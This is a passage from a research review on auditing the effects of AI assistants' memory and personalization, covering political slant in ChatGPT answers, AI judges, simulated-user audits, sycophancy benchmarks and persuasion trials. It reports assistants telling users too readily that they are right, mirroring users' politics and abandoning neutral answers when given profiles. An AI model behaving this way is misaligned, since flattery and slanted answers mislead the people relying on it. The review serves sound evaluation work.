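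The project's two published examples show that large differences occur, but not how common they are. A Republican in Ohio whose main concern was prescription drug costs asked for voting advice and got an answer that scored −1.5 with memory off and 0 with it on. For a Democrat in Michigan who cared most about protecting democracy, the answer scored 0 with memory off. With memory on, it recommended the Democratic candidate and scored −3.

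The excess also doesn't show which way memory shifts answers, and it can be positive even if memory only makes answers more erratic. Suppose answers always score 0 with memory off, and +1 or −1 equally often with memory on. The average slant is the same in both settings, but every memory-on answer is 1 point away from every memory-off answer. The size of the excess depends on which gap between repeated answers the auditor subtracts. It is 1 if the auditor subtracts only the gap between memory-off answers, as in the project's summary, and 0.5 if the auditor subtracts the average gap within both settings, as in its diagram.

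#### Slant toward the user's own party

To find the direction, auditors can average the two scores in each setting and subtract the memory-off average from the memory-on average, keeping the sign. In the first example, the averages are +0.75 with memory on and −0.25 with it off, so memory moved the answers 1.0 point toward the Republican side. Shifts toward the user's party count as positive, so this one is +1.0 for a Republican and −1.0 for a Democrat. Auditors don't need to subtract repeat variation here, because chance moves answers toward the user's party as often as away from it.

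In the real accounts, memory moved answers 0.10 standard deviations toward the user's own party on average. This evidence is weaker than the evidence for the excess, since chance alone could produce such a result nearly one time in 20. If the answers to Democrats and Republicans moved equally, the gap between them grew by 0.20 standard deviations. But most of the movement could have been in the answers to one party's users. In Hagar's experiment, a memory that the user was a Republican changed the cited sources much more than a memory that the user was a Democrat.

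The judges found that ChatGPT told people outright how to vote in only 2 of 576 voting-advice answers. Both answers came with memory on, but that would happen by chance one time in four, so it is not evidence that memory makes recommendations more likely.

The slant seems to come from what the answers emphasized, since the researchers found no substantial differences in sources or tone. Tameez (2026), in a Nieman Lab item also called *What does ChatGPT say about the election?*, quotes two smaller differences from the audit: answers with memory were 3% shorter and cited government websites slightly less often. Hagar found larger changes in sources, but those models had an explicit note about the user's party or favourite publisher. Many real users' notes probably contain no such statement, so the model would have to guess.

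#### How far the result reaches

The project calls its analysis preliminary and says the numbers may change. A sample of 160 people in five closely contested states can't represent all ChatGPT users, and the audit covered only one assistant, in the last days of a campaign. The questions were also scripted, whereas real users choose what to ask and how to word it, so someone who never asks ChatGPT about tariffs won't receive the slanted answer.

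ChatGPT often has access to a user's full name and approximate location even when memory is off. A name can suggest a person's sex or ethnicity, and a model could use either to guess their politics. Because the name and location were available in both settings, their effect mostly cancels out of the comparison. The audit therefore estimates what memory adds, and the total effect of personalization could be larger.

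Audit chats can affect later answers in the same account. If ChatGPT saves the first memory-on chat, it may draw on that chat when asked the same question in the second, making the two answers more alike than independent repeats would be. A scripted remark about caring most about the cost of living could also end up in a participant's notes. Auditors should check for such traces and help participants remove them.

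The audit measured answers, so it can't show whether the slant changed anyone's beliefs or vote. Its design is still the best available for measuring the slant, because each participant serves as their own comparison.

### Donated data and browser extensions

Every audit through real users' accounts depends on what users agree to share, because researchers can't see the accounts themselves. In data donation, users request a copy of their records from a company and give it to researchers. Dash and colleagues studied the ChatGPT notes of 80 people who did this, using Article 15 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, according to KIberblick's *Studie* (2026). It is simpler to pay people to copy out part of their account. Wang, Ho and Koyejo offered ChatGPT users an extra $0.40 to paste in their stored memories.

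Donated records have one big advantage over scripted questions, which is that they contain conversations people had for their own reasons, usually before they had heard of the study. They also let researchers check a company's description of its product. Zaman and Hoque point out that in early 2026 OpenAI's help page stressed that users were in control and could teach ChatGPT something new by telling it, but in the donated logs ChatGPT had created nearly all of its notes without being asked.

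A donated log contains only the answer the user received, not the one the assistant would have given without memory. Researchers can use it to study what people ask and what a company stores, but not to measure the effect of memory. Replaying the question through the API wouldn't solve this, because the API doesn't include the rest of the product built around the model.

A browser extension can run the experiment itself, as in the Princeton audit. It can open a new chat and send identical wording every time, which makes it more reliable than copying by hand. When Wang, Ho and Koyejo checked 50 of the chat links their participants had submitted, 15 didn't work and three led to a different question. Of the other 32, four showed earlier messages in the same chat, although participants had been told to start a new chat each time.

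The extension works inside a page that also displays the user's private chats, so participants have to trust its developers. A redesign of the website can break the extension during a study. Wang, Baumann and colleagues also warn that companies' terms of service may restrict automated use of their chat interfaces, even for research.

Consent is difficult with either method. A participant can agree to share their own conversations but can't consent for the friend whose illness they described or the colleague whose email they pasted in. Scripted questions reduce the problem because researchers see only the replies to their own prompts, though those replies can still include details about other people from the assistant's memory.

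Letting participants remove material protects them but can bias the result. In the Princeton audit, participants read every answer before sharing it and could hide any part, and software then removed remaining sensitive information. People are most likely to hide personal details, which should appear mainly in answers that used memory, so the deleted passages may be the most personalized. The gaps could also help a judge guess which answers used memory. Reporting how much text participants hid in each setting would be a simple check.

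Of the 1,606 people who started the 800-user survey, about half dropped out. Some were reluctant to log in or create an account, and others got frustrated with slow replies. In an audit that switches memory on and off in each account, dropouts can make the average unrepresentative, although the comparison within each account is still fair. Suppose memory shifts answers by 0.20 points for heavy users and 0.05 for light users. If heavy users are 30% of the population but 70% of the sample, the average shift will be 0.155 in the audit but 0.095 in the population.

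If a sample has too many heavy users, auditors can correct for this by giving each light user more weight, but only if they know the share of heavy users in the population. They usually don't, because only the company has usage figures for everyone. Weighting also can't correct for something nobody recorded, such as a tendency for people with embarrassing chat histories to refuse to take part.

### Checking the AI judges

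Scoring thousands of long answers by hand is slow and expensive, so most audits now use AI judges. The standard way to check a judge is to have people score a sample of the same answers. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues first wrote a codebook of scoring rules and revised it after practice rounds. Several people then scored a new sample independently and settled their disagreements by discussion. The researchers compared the AI judge's scores with the agreed scores before using it on the rest.

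Agreement beyond chance is more informative than raw agreement. When three people in that study judged whether questions were asking for shopping advice, all three agreed 89.3% of the time. But software had already selected questions that looked like requests for advice, so people who mostly answered "yes" would often have agreed anyway. On a scale that corrects for this, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance, they scored 0.65.

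People often disagree more than that about subtler qualities. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, two human graders scored behaviours such as sycophancy and pushback, and their scores had a correlation of only 0.41. Each grader agreed more closely with the AI judge than with the other human. The study's main results stayed the same whichever grader the researchers used, which is more reassuring than any single agreement figure.

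AI judges also have biases that people may not share. According to *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026), earlier research found that an answer's position, length and model family can sway a judge regardless of the answer's quality. The Princeton researchers shuffled the answers, which deals with position, and a 3% difference in length is probably too small to matter much. One judge came from the same company as ChatGPT, so it was sensible to add a judge from another company, though this wouldn't reveal a bias that both judges share.

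The instructions can also bias the judge. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) tested a judge that accepted or rejected answers after seeing a few examples. When most of the examples were acceptances, the judge became far too lenient and raised the measured accuracy on one benchmark by 26.8 points. Examples skewed toward rejection had no comparable effect. The paper didn't test judges that use a scale like Princeton's, but its advice to check a judge against people on each new kind of material applies to them too.

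Comparing answers within one account removes some of these errors. If a judge scores every answer half a point too far toward the Democrats, the difference between memory on and memory off is still correct. But the comparison doesn't remove errors that depend on memory. A judge might read a mention of the user's union job as a sign of Democratic slant, even if the political content was the same. Such mentions would also let the judge identify which answers were personalized, even without labels.

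#### Correcting the judge with human labels

A small set of human scores can correct errors of this kind in an average. The method is called prediction-powered inference, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives its simplest form:

corrected average = judge's average − judge's average error on the answers that people also scored

Suppose a judge scores 2,000 comparisons between memory on and memory off, and the average shift is 0.10 points toward the user's party. People and the judge both score another 100 comparisons chosen at random, and the judge's estimates of the shift average 0.04 points higher than people's. The corrected shift is 0.10 − 0.04 = 0.06 points.

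The uncertainty has two sources, one for each sample:

standard error = √(variance of the judge's scores ÷ 2,000 + variance of the judge's errors ÷ 100)

If the standard deviation is 0.8 for the judge's scores and 0.4 for its errors, the standard error is about 0.044. That is nearly half the 0.08 that the 100 human scores alone would give, assuming they vary as much as the judge's. But the corrected shift of 0.06 is still less than two standard errors from zero, so it could be chance. Once a judge has scored a large sample, the number of human scores limits the precision. Another 300 human scores would reduce the standard error to 0.027, while having the judge score another 2,000 comparisons would only reduce it to 0.042.

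A refinement called power tuning gives the judge less weight when it is less accurate. *Prediction-Powered Inference Across Many Tasks for AI Evaluation & Social Science Research* (Emmenegger, Stahler and Podimata, 2026) shows that the gain depends on the correlation between the judge's scores and people's. When people have scored only a small part of the material, a correlation of 0.9 reduces the variance of the estimate by up to 81% compared with human scores alone, while a correlation of 0.5 reduces it by only 25%. The gain will probably be nearer the lower figure for subtle qualities on which even people disagree.

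Emmenegger and colleagues used the method to study a question close to Princeton's, whether models give substantively different answers about an election when they receive different information about the user. With many models and many kinds of user, such an audit involves dozens of comparisons, each with few human scores. For each comparison, they used the other comparisons to estimate how the judge's scores relate to people's, then used that comparison's own human scores to remove the remaining bias. This made the estimates noticeably more precise when human scores were scarce. The approach improves on power tuning only if the relationship between the judge's scores and people's is curved, for example if the judge exaggerates small differences but not large ones.

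All of these methods need more than a handful of human scores. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) cites a finding that with so few scores, the correction can do worse than ignoring the judge, and its software requires at least 15. People must also score a random sample of the answers under study, including enough from each group whose results the audit reports separately. For partisan slant, the scorers should include both Democrats and Republicans, because the correction adjusts the judge's results toward the scorers' judgments.

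## Audits with simulated users

A simulated user, also called a sock puppet, is a profile or account that auditors run in place of a real person. Auditors can change a simulated user's age, for example, to see whether the assistant's answers change, which they can't do with a volunteer. Audits through real accounts also cover only the people who volunteer.

### Pasted profiles, replayed histories and live accounts

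The cheapest method is to write a short profile of an invented person, add a question and send both to the model through its API. Wang, Ho and Koyejo, whose study also recruited 800 real users, made each profile by randomly combining a one-line description with five sentences from another collection. The profiles could therefore contradict themselves, for example by describing a serving mayor as retired.

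Replaying a history means giving the model old conversations instead of a description of the user. The same study used conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real chats with ChatGPT. One version placed a random conversation before the question. Another searched 478,000 conversations for those most similar to the question, roughly as an assistant might search a user's old chats.

Audits that paste in profiles or replay histories usually use the API, so they leave out the product around the model. Wang, Baumann and colleagues found that the product can change the answers considerably. A live account uses the product itself and builds up a history as it acts. A script can control the account, for example by liking every video on a chosen topic. *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (2026) used a language model to label each video's topic and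 stance, then used the labels to guide the account's reactions. An AI agent has more freedom than a script because it reads each item and decides what its character would do.

Live accounts are also the hardest to run because platforms try to detect and suspend them. The TikTok auditors connected theirs through US residential IP addresses and logged in as rarely as possible.

### Changing one signal and nothing else

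Suppose a social media feed shows a 25-year-old and a 55-year-old different posts. The platform may be responding to their ages or to what they click on, and with real users the two are hard to separate because people of different ages click on different things. Morosini and colleagues separated them on X in four steps:

1. They built 14 personas by combining demographic traits, drawn mostly from US Census figures, with one of nine political types defined by the Pew Research Center.
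2. They wrote each persona into a fixed prompt for OpenAI's GPT-4o. The model read every post in the feed and chose to like it, follow its author, read the replies or ignore it.
3. They gave each persona 80 accounts and randomly divided these into four groups of 20. One group had a profile that matched the persona. Each of the others changed one thing that X could see or infer: the user's age (from the birth date), gender (from the display name) or location (from the internet address).
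4. They compared what X showed each changed group with what it showed the matching group.

The prompt never changed within a persona. An agent playing a young progressive went on behaving like one even when its profile gave a birth date in the 1960s. Call this rule of behaviour π, the original signal s<sub>0</sub> and the changed signal s<sub>1</sub>. If *Y* is the outcome, such as the share of toxic posts in the feed, the effect of the signal is

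effect = E[Y | s<sub>1</sub>, π] − E[Y | s<sub>0</sub>, π]

Comparing a younger real user with an older one would instead give E[Y | s<sub>1</sub>, π<sub>1</sub>] − E[Y | s<sub>0</sub>, π<sub>0</sub>], which mixes the platform's response to age with its response to behaviour.

The method gives every agent the same rule for choosing what to click, but their clicks can differ. If X shows an older-looking account different posts, the agent will like different posts, and X will adapt to those likes. The estimate includes this feedback, which real users would also experience.

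GPT-4o doesn't have to imitate people perfectly for this to work. If it clicks "like" on angry posts slightly too often in every group, the error largely cancels out when the groups are compared. Unrealistic behaviour would matter if it changed how much X relied on the profile. For example, the prompt encouraged agents to interact with at least one in every five posts. An account that active might give X so much data about its interests that its stated age had little effect.

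### What the agents found on X

The researchers ran the 1,120 accounts from November 5, 2024, the day of the US presidential election, to November 28, and recorded over 200,000 exposures to posts. Each day, every account had eight sessions of about ten minutes, half on the algorithmic For You feed and half on the chronological Following feed. For each of six kinds of post, including political, toxic and left-leaning ones, the researchers subtracted its share of the Following feed from its share of the For You feed. They then tested whether changing the profile changed this difference.

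Averaged over all personas, the three signals mostly did not change the share of each kind of post. Of the 18 estimates (three signals for each of six kinds of post), only two were statistically significant at the 5% level. An older age raised the share of toxic posts by 0.8 percentage points, and a more urban location lowered the share of polarizing posts by 1.6 points. Neither result remained significant after correcting for the number of tests, and about one in 18 would be expected to reach the 5% level by chance.

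Of 252 estimates for individual personas, 26 were significant, about twice the 13 expected by chance. For all six kinds of post, a joint test rejected the hypothesis that every persona's effect was zero. The difference between average and individual effects was clearest for left-leaning posts. None of their three average effects was significant, but seven of the effects on individual personas were, and the estimates varied in size and direction.

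Some of the variation in direction comes from the study's design, because changing the age could make one persona older and another younger. But the pooled analysis allowed for this and still found almost nothing, so X probably responded differently to different kinds of user. Each group had only 20 accounts, too few to establish which personas X treated differently, and perhaps half of the 26 significant results are flukes. The researchers call this part of their analysis exploratory.

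The comparison between the two feeds gave firmer results. Toxic posts were 39% more common in the For You feed than in the Following feed, and right-leaning posts were 23% more common, but left-leaning posts showed no clear difference. For agents with left-leaning personas, toxic posts were 80% more common, while right-leaning agents saw no clear increase. However, all the accounts were new, and X may rely more on profile details when an account has little history.

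### Moving the method to an assistant

On X, an agent reacts to posts that other people have written, but with an assistant it has to write its own messages, and their wording can reveal its character's age, education and politics. If every question already reveals this information, changing a stored note about it would have little effect. One solution is to let the agent write freely in the conversations that build up its history, then have it ask test questions that are worded identically for every account.

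An assistant also has no chronological feed to serve as a baseline, so the nearest equivalent is the same account with memory off.

The hardest part may be giving the assistant the user trait being tested. Changing a birth date on X is easy, but an auditor can't always get an assistant to store a chosen memory. In *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025) tried to give two ChatGPT accounts opposite views on abortion, guns, vaccination and diversity programmes. They typed the four statements up to ten times, but ChatGPT saved none. When they argued for abortion rights in a longer conversation, ChatGPT saved a note after eight messages, then saved support for diversity programmes after a single sentence. On the other account, it saved no note after 11 messages in favour of gun rights.

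Two accounts that should differ only in politics can therefore end up with different amounts of conversation and different kinds of notes. ChatGPT's newer memory system may pick up political views more easily, but the auditor would have even less control over the wording. Custom instructions are easier to control because the auditor types them in, and in this study they affected the answers in much the same way as memory. Claude's editable notes should also make control easier.

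Karadal and Keküllüoğlu then asked eight questions that weren't directly about the four topics. The accounts with Republican-leaning views got more answers that mentioned the economy and local issues, while those with Democratic-leaning views got more that mentioned democracy and global issues. Chance could account for some of this, because the researchers used only one account for each set of memories and interpreted the answers qualitatively. Adapting the X audit to assistants would require dozens of accounts for each persona, and several answers from each account to every question.

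### Agreeing with users and mirroring their politics

Most researchers avoid these problems by putting the memory directly into an API prompt. They ask the same question with the memory, without it, or with a different one. This shows how a model responds to a memory, but not which memories a product would store or retrieve.

Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) used this method in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* to separate two behaviours that people often treat as one. Agreement sycophancy means telling users too readily that they are right. Perspective sycophancy means explaining an issue from the user's point of view, which a model can do without praising or endorsing anything.

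Researchers from MIT and Penn State had 38 US college students use a chatbot based on GPT-4.1 Mini for two weeks, with an average of 90 messages each. To test agreement, they took ten personal conflicts from a Reddit forum where readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong, and asked five models for a verdict. An answer counted as agreement if it didn't suggest that the user had done anything wrong. The models answered with no context, with a student's real conversations, or with a memory profile the researchers had generated from those conversations.

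| Model | Agreement with no context | Change with real conversations | Change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | Not significant | Not significant |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | Not significant |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |

A short memory profile had a much larger effect than the full conversations on three of the five models. The profile came with an instruction to personalize the answer, and the researchers suspect that this instruction mattered more than the information. Another result supports this suspicion. Agreement still rose when they gave the models unrelated conversations that contained nothing about any user, by 15 points for Llama 4 Scout, 9 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 5 for GPT-4.1 Mini. An audit that compares a memory only with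 an empty prompt may therefore be measuring the effect of extra text, so it also needs a placebo, such as the houseplant note in Hagar's experiment.

In a test for political mirroring, two models each suggested a government policy on topics such as abortion and taxes, with and without access to a student's conversations. The students rated how close each answer was to their own views on a four-point scale. On average, access to the conversations made no significant difference. But the models had also guessed each student's politics, and mirroring rose with the accuracy of the guess. When a student had rated the guess "very accurate", they rated the answers a quarter to half a point closer to their views than students did when the model had declined to guess.

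An assistant that readily agrees with users encourages all of them in the same way, so the effect should show up in a population average, whereas the effects of political mirroring can cancel out. The assistant also has to work out a user's politics before it can mirror them, so an audit would miss mirroring if its simulated users had no discernible politics. Jain and colleagues' evidence on mirroring comes from only 38 students and two models that are now old.

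### Benchmarks that swap memories

*PersistBench* tested 18 models on 200 combinations of stored memories and a question that called for a neutral answer. Each model had three tries at each combination, and a single bad answer counted as a failure. By this standard, the median model failed on 97.8% of the combinations. With only one try, the median failure rate was about 87%, and individual models ranged from 36% for GPT-5.2 to 99% for Grok 4. The researchers had used a search procedure to find combinations that made models fail, so these rates are a poor guide to how often models fail in ordinary use.

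The benchmark gives better evidence about the cause. On a sample of 50 questions, the researchers replaced the memories with ones written for other questions, and failure rates fell from between 59% and 100% to between 6% and 42%, depending on the model. The prompt still contained memories, so the content of the original ones must have caused most of the failures. This seems to conflict with Jain and colleagues' test, where unrelated conversations had an effect, but the tasks were different. A model can excuse someone's behaviour without any information about them, but it can't defer to a belief that the prompt doesn't reveal.

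*Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (Wang, Wu et al., 2026) compared the effects of profiles and retrieved memories. Its benchmark, PRISK, gave 13 models a question with no context, with a ten-item profile, with retrieved conversations, or with both. One score, from 0 to 100, measured how well a model kept a neutral stance instead of adopting the user's preferences. The models averaged 87 with no context, 67 with retrieved conversations, 31 with a profile and 25 with both. Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 55.1 to 0.9 when it received a profile, while GPT-5.4 mini fell only from 99.5 to 64.6.

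The researchers also reversed the preference in the profile, for example from option A to option B, and 94.8% of the answers flipped. This is stronger evidence than a comparison with an empty prompt, because the two prompts were almost identical. However, the preferences were not necessarily political, and the profiles were unusually complete, covering age, income, health and emotional state. A real assistant may know much less about a user.

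When given a user's profile, the models also mentioned fewer of the options that would have been useful to that person, on average 43% instead of 81%. In the 800-user study, however, answers from real accounts were more varied than those from the API. These findings are compatible, because personalization can increase the variety of answers across a population while showing each user fewer options.

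An audit should also test whether a model uses a memory only when it applies. *ConMem* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) proposes three questions for each memory: one where it should help, one where it should make no difference, and one where a changed detail makes it misleading. For example, an assistant might wrongly record that a user is vegetarian after the user books dinner for a vegetarian colleague. A request for a steakhouse would reveal the mistake. One AI judge compares the answers without knowing which used the memory, and another decides whether the memory caused the difference.

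Zhang and colleagues designed the method to decide which memories to store, but it was right only slightly more often than storing everything would have been (75% versus 72% of the time). The three questions are still a good template for auditors, who could ask each one repeatedly to tell a memory's effect from chance, instead of relying on a judge.

### How realistic simulated users are

The 800-user study directly compared simulated users with real accounts on the same nine requests for recommendations. Answers were less varied with both kinds of replayed history than with real accounts, and tended to be more varied with invented profiles. One likely reason is that a replayed conversation lacks the user's name, location and other chats, while a randomly assembled profile contains several striking facts that a model tends to use.

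To check whether a simulation is realistic, auditors need to compare which answers real and simulated users receive, ideally for people with similar backgrounds. Matching the variety of answers would not be enough. If an assistant recommends 50 restaurants to real accounts in a city and 50 others to simulated users, the two sets are equally varied but have no restaurants in common.

In longer conversations, simulated users also have to react realistically to what the assistant tells them. Huang (2026), in *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, had models write the user's next message in real chats where the assistant had clearly challenged or endorsed something the user believed. Among the real users who replied, 20.5% pushed back after a challenge and 8.2% after an endorsement. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, playing the user, pushed back 27.1% of the time in both cases.

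Luna responded mainly to whether the assistant was right. In one conversation, a user argued that nothing ever falls into a black hole as seen from outside, and the assistant endorsed part of the argument. The real user then repeated the claim, but Luna, playing that user, disputed it. Claude Opus 5.5 came closer to matching how much more often real users push back when the assistant challenges them than when it endorses their view, but it pushed back about twice as often as real users overall. Showing Luna examples of real replies brought its overall pushback rate closer to the human one, but didn't make it more sensitive to whether the assistant challenged or endorsed the user's view.

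In an audit of whether an assistant reinforces false beliefs, a simulated believer who keeps correcting the assistant's mistakes would make it look safer than it is. Overly cooperative simulators can also mislead an audit. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people and found the simulators too cooperative and too alike, which made AI agents seem more successful than they were with real users. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) also found a large gap between the behavior of real users and that of 24 simulators in coding and writing tasks.

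These failures matter much less when the auditor asks one scripted question, because the simulated user never has to reply and only the profile or history needs to be realistic. Auditors who want to simulate whole conversations should first check their simulator against real conversations, as Huang did, and also test its reactions as well as its style.

### Weighting the personas

Even perfectly realistic personas can give a misleading average, because auditors decide how many of each kind to run. Suppose memory moves answers toward the user's own party by 0 points for people with little interest in politics, 0.2 for moderate partisans and 0.3 for strong partisans. An audit with one persona of each kind would report

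(0 + 0.2 + 0.3) ÷ 3 = 0.167

If the groups make up 70%, 20% and 10% of users, the average over the population is

0.7 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.07

The unweighted figure is more than twice as large, and it also looks more certain. If each group's estimate has a standard error of 0.05, the unweighted average has a standard error of 0.029, so 0.167 would look highly significant. The weighted average has a standard error of 0.05 × √(0.7² + 0.2² + 0.1²), or about 0.037, so 0.07 could be due to chance. Most of that uncertainty comes from the largest group, so an auditor who wants a precise population average should give that group the most accounts, even if its answers hardly change.

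A regulator interested in how many people an assistant affects should weight each group by its share of users, while one interested in how often the assistant gives slanted answers should weight by share of conversations. Suppose the strong partisans are only 10% of users but have half of all political conversations, while the moderates have 20% and everyone else has 30%. If the shift is 0.3 for strong partisans, 0.2 for moderates and 0 for everyone else, the average shift per conversation is 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.19.

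Morosini and colleagues drew their personas' traits from population figures and adjusted the ages for social media use, so weighting the personas equally was a reasonable start. But with only 14 personas, one more or one fewer of a given type changes that type's share by 7 percentage points. Surveys can estimate how many assistant users are Democrats or over 60, but probably not how many have told their assistant enough to reveal their politics. Jain and colleagues' results suggest that an audit of political mirroring needs this last figure most.

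## Trials of whether personalization changes beliefs and habits

Simulated users have no opinions or habits to change, so measuring influence requires experiments with people. In the largest experiments that randomized personalization, it added little to the influence an assistant has without it. Some other experiments reported much larger effects, partly because they compared personalization with something other than an unpersonalized assistant or measured a different outcome.

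### Five days of relationship advice

In *Tailored to you*, the Google DeepMind trial from September 2026, Akbulut and colleagues randomly assigned people to a chatbot with memory, one with a survey profile, or a control with neither. Participants talked with their chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day, each time about a set topic, such as setting boundaries with someone who drained their energy or planning a difficult conversation.

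The memory version received a growing summary of the participant's earlier conversations. The survey version received, from the first day, a profile that a Gemini model had written from a long questionnaire about the participant's personality, values, politics, hobbies and recent life events. Participants in every group filled in the questionnaire. Of the 1,107 people who finished the first session, 999 finished all five, and the researchers analyzed data from 992. Dropout did not differ detectably between the groups.

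After each session, participants chose one of seven pictures to show how close they felt to the chatbot. Closeness rose by about 0.15 points per session, or 0.6 points between the first day and the last. Averaged over the five days, it was 4.16 in the control group, 4.18 with memory and 4.22 with the survey profile, and chance could easily explain these differences. Participants also described their conversations as increasingly deep and intimate over the five days, and personalization had no detectable effect on this increase either.

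Participants noticed the personalization. On a seven-point scale, they rated the memory version 0.8 points and the survey version 0.9 points more personalized than the control.

The trial also tested whether people would accept bad suggestions from the chatbot. On the last day, participants were asked to list uses for a paperclip and promised a bonus for each workable one. They could copy suggestions from an assistant, but half of these were impossible, such as extending a wifi signal. Neither personalized group copied detectably more of the impossible suggestions than the control group. The memory group copied about half a suggestion more than the control group from the workable half, which is little evidence of misplaced trust.

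Self-disclosure did rise faster in the memory group. A Gemini model counted how often participants revealed a feeling, opinion, experience or fact about themselves, and the count rose by about 0.25 per session in the memory group and 0.16 in the control group. The two groups described their conversations as equally intimate, so if the result holds up, an audit that relied on users' own reports would miss it. But the analysis was exploratory and did not correct for the number of tests, and the difference in the average count (3.34 against 3.04) fell just short of significance.

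Participants also rated how comfortable they would be asking various advisers about personal issues. After five days, people in the control and memory groups had become less comfortable asking acquaintances, friends and experts such as therapists. The survey group did not become less comfortable asking friends or experts. It differed significantly from the control group for experts, by 0.30 points on a seven-point scale, but the difference for friends was not quite significant.

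The researchers suggest that a chatbot that remembers yesterday's conversation feels more like a person than one working from a questionnaire, and so can more easily take a person's place. The trial didn't test this explanation. Every group also used a chatbot, so the drop could have come from thinking about difficult relationships for five days.

### An effect of memory before there was any memory

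Participants also rated their agreement that they would act on the day's advice. After the first session, the survey group scored 0.39 points lower than the control group on a seven-point scale, and the memory group 0.34 points lower. The researchers suggest that people may resent a chatbot that seems to know them before they have built any rapport. That could explain the survey group's lower score, but it doesn't fit the memory group's, because the memory version had no earlier sessions to draw on.

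In a footnote, the researchers point to the personalized versions' different instructions as a likelier cause. Both sets of instructions told the model that it had the user's personal context, that very few of its answers should be generic, and that it should work personal details into its suggestions. They also told it to match the user's tone and emotional intensity, an instruction missing from the published control prompt. A model told to personalize without any personal information to use could plausibly give worse advice than one that simply answers the question.

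Because of this flaw, the memory group got the instructions without the memory on the first day, which makes that day a kind of placebo test. If the effect of the instructions stayed constant, any change in the gap after that day would be the effect of memory. The gap closed by 0.02 points per session, which is indistinguishable from zero, and at that rate the memory group would still have been about 0.26 points behind on the fifth day. Memory itself therefore had no detectable effect on whether people intended to follow the advice.

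Jain and colleagues suspected the same problem in their tests of sycophancy. A company that wants to know the effect of its memory feature as sold can reasonably test the whole bundle, because its customers get the whole bundle. To find out whether the stored information is responsible, researchers need four groups: one with memory and instructions, one with each alone, and one with neither. Then

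effect of memory = ½ × [(both − instructions only) + (memory only − neither)]

The instructions-only group should also get placebo notes, so that the model isn't looking for information that doesn't exist.

### Four weeks with memory

Five days may be too short for a chatbot's memory to matter. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which 1,996 British adults talked to a chatbot for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers mainly studied warmth, adjusting the model's internal activity to make it behave more like a friend or more like a tool. They also randomly assigned 999 participants to a version that had summaries of their earlier conversations, while the other 997 used one that started afresh each day.

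Memory had no detectable effect on how likeable, engaging or helpful people found the chatbot, or on their emotional and social health. The trial was precise enough that an effect on emotional health larger than about 0.1 standard deviations is unlikely. Participants did notice the memory. When asked whether the chatbot seemed to remember earlier conversations, they rated it 83.6 out of 100 with memory and 33.0 without.

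Memory did affect how people thought about AI. It moved their view of the chatbot 3.0 points from "tool" toward "friend" on a 100-point scale, and made AI assistants in general seem 4.5 points more conscious. Warmth had larger effects on both, of 14.5 and 11.0 points. Kirk and colleagues told the memory version to use what it remembered, so memory's small effects could come partly from that instruction.

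The same trial also collected data that could show whether weeks of memory make an assistant more persuasive, but the researchers left these data for a separate paper. Half of the participants discussed British policy with the chatbot, which argued for one side, and rated their support for the policy before and after each conversation. Participants also discussed giving part of a £5 bonus to charity.

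Repeated use seems to matter more than memory in both trials, but neither had a randomized group that carried on as usual. *Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent* (Chandra, Hernandez and colleagues, 2025) made that comparison, though with only 149 people and without varying personalization. Over five weeks, participants who agreed to use a commercial chatbot every day for emotional and social purposes became more attached to it. The increase was 33 percentage points larger than in a group that used AI as usual.

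### Models with orders to persuade

For *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, researchers told 19 models to change people's political views. In three experiments, 76,977 British adults talked with a model that argued for a set position on one of 707 political issues. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average, and participants rated their agreement with that position from 0 to 100 before and after.

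The researchers tried three ways of tailoring the arguments:

- They put the participant's starting opinion, and the reasons the participant gave for it, into the model's prompt.
- They trained models on conversations that included this information and nine further facts, such as age and party.
- They trained a second model on the same information to pick the most persuasive of several draft replies.

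Pooled across methods, tailoring added 0.43 points to the change in opinion (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64), and no method added more than 1 point in any experiment. The average conversation moved opinions by 9.4 points, more than 20 times as much as tailoring added. Telling a model to focus on facts and evidence added 2.3 points compared with a basic instruction to be persuasive.

One reason for the small gain may be that any conversation is partly tailored. A participant who says that a tax would hurt their business will get an answer about businesses, whether or not the model has a profile. In the DeepMind trial, too, the control version could use everything a participant had said that day. These experiments therefore measured the effect of adding stored information to a chatbot that already adapts to what participants say in the conversation.

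### Why other experiments found more

The largest figure in this literature comes from a 2025 study of debates by Salvi and colleagues. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) cites the study as evidence that personalization raises the odds of persuasion by 81.2% over a persuader without personal data, which would turn an even chance into a 64% chance. But *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) and *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) describe the study as comparing models that had demographic data with human debaters. If so, the figure combines GPT-4's advantage over people with the gain from tailoring, and it can't be compared with the 0.43 points.

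An experiment on social networks has a similar problem. Around the time of the 2024 US election, Proma, Pate and colleagues (2025), in *Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks*, asked 1,265 people to rate how much they believed political statements, some of them false. The control group then saw three other participants' answers. The treatment group saw two, plus a message from a bot that had been told whether the statement was true and that tailored its message to the reader's predicted news sources and preferred style of argument. Both groups could then revise their ratings.

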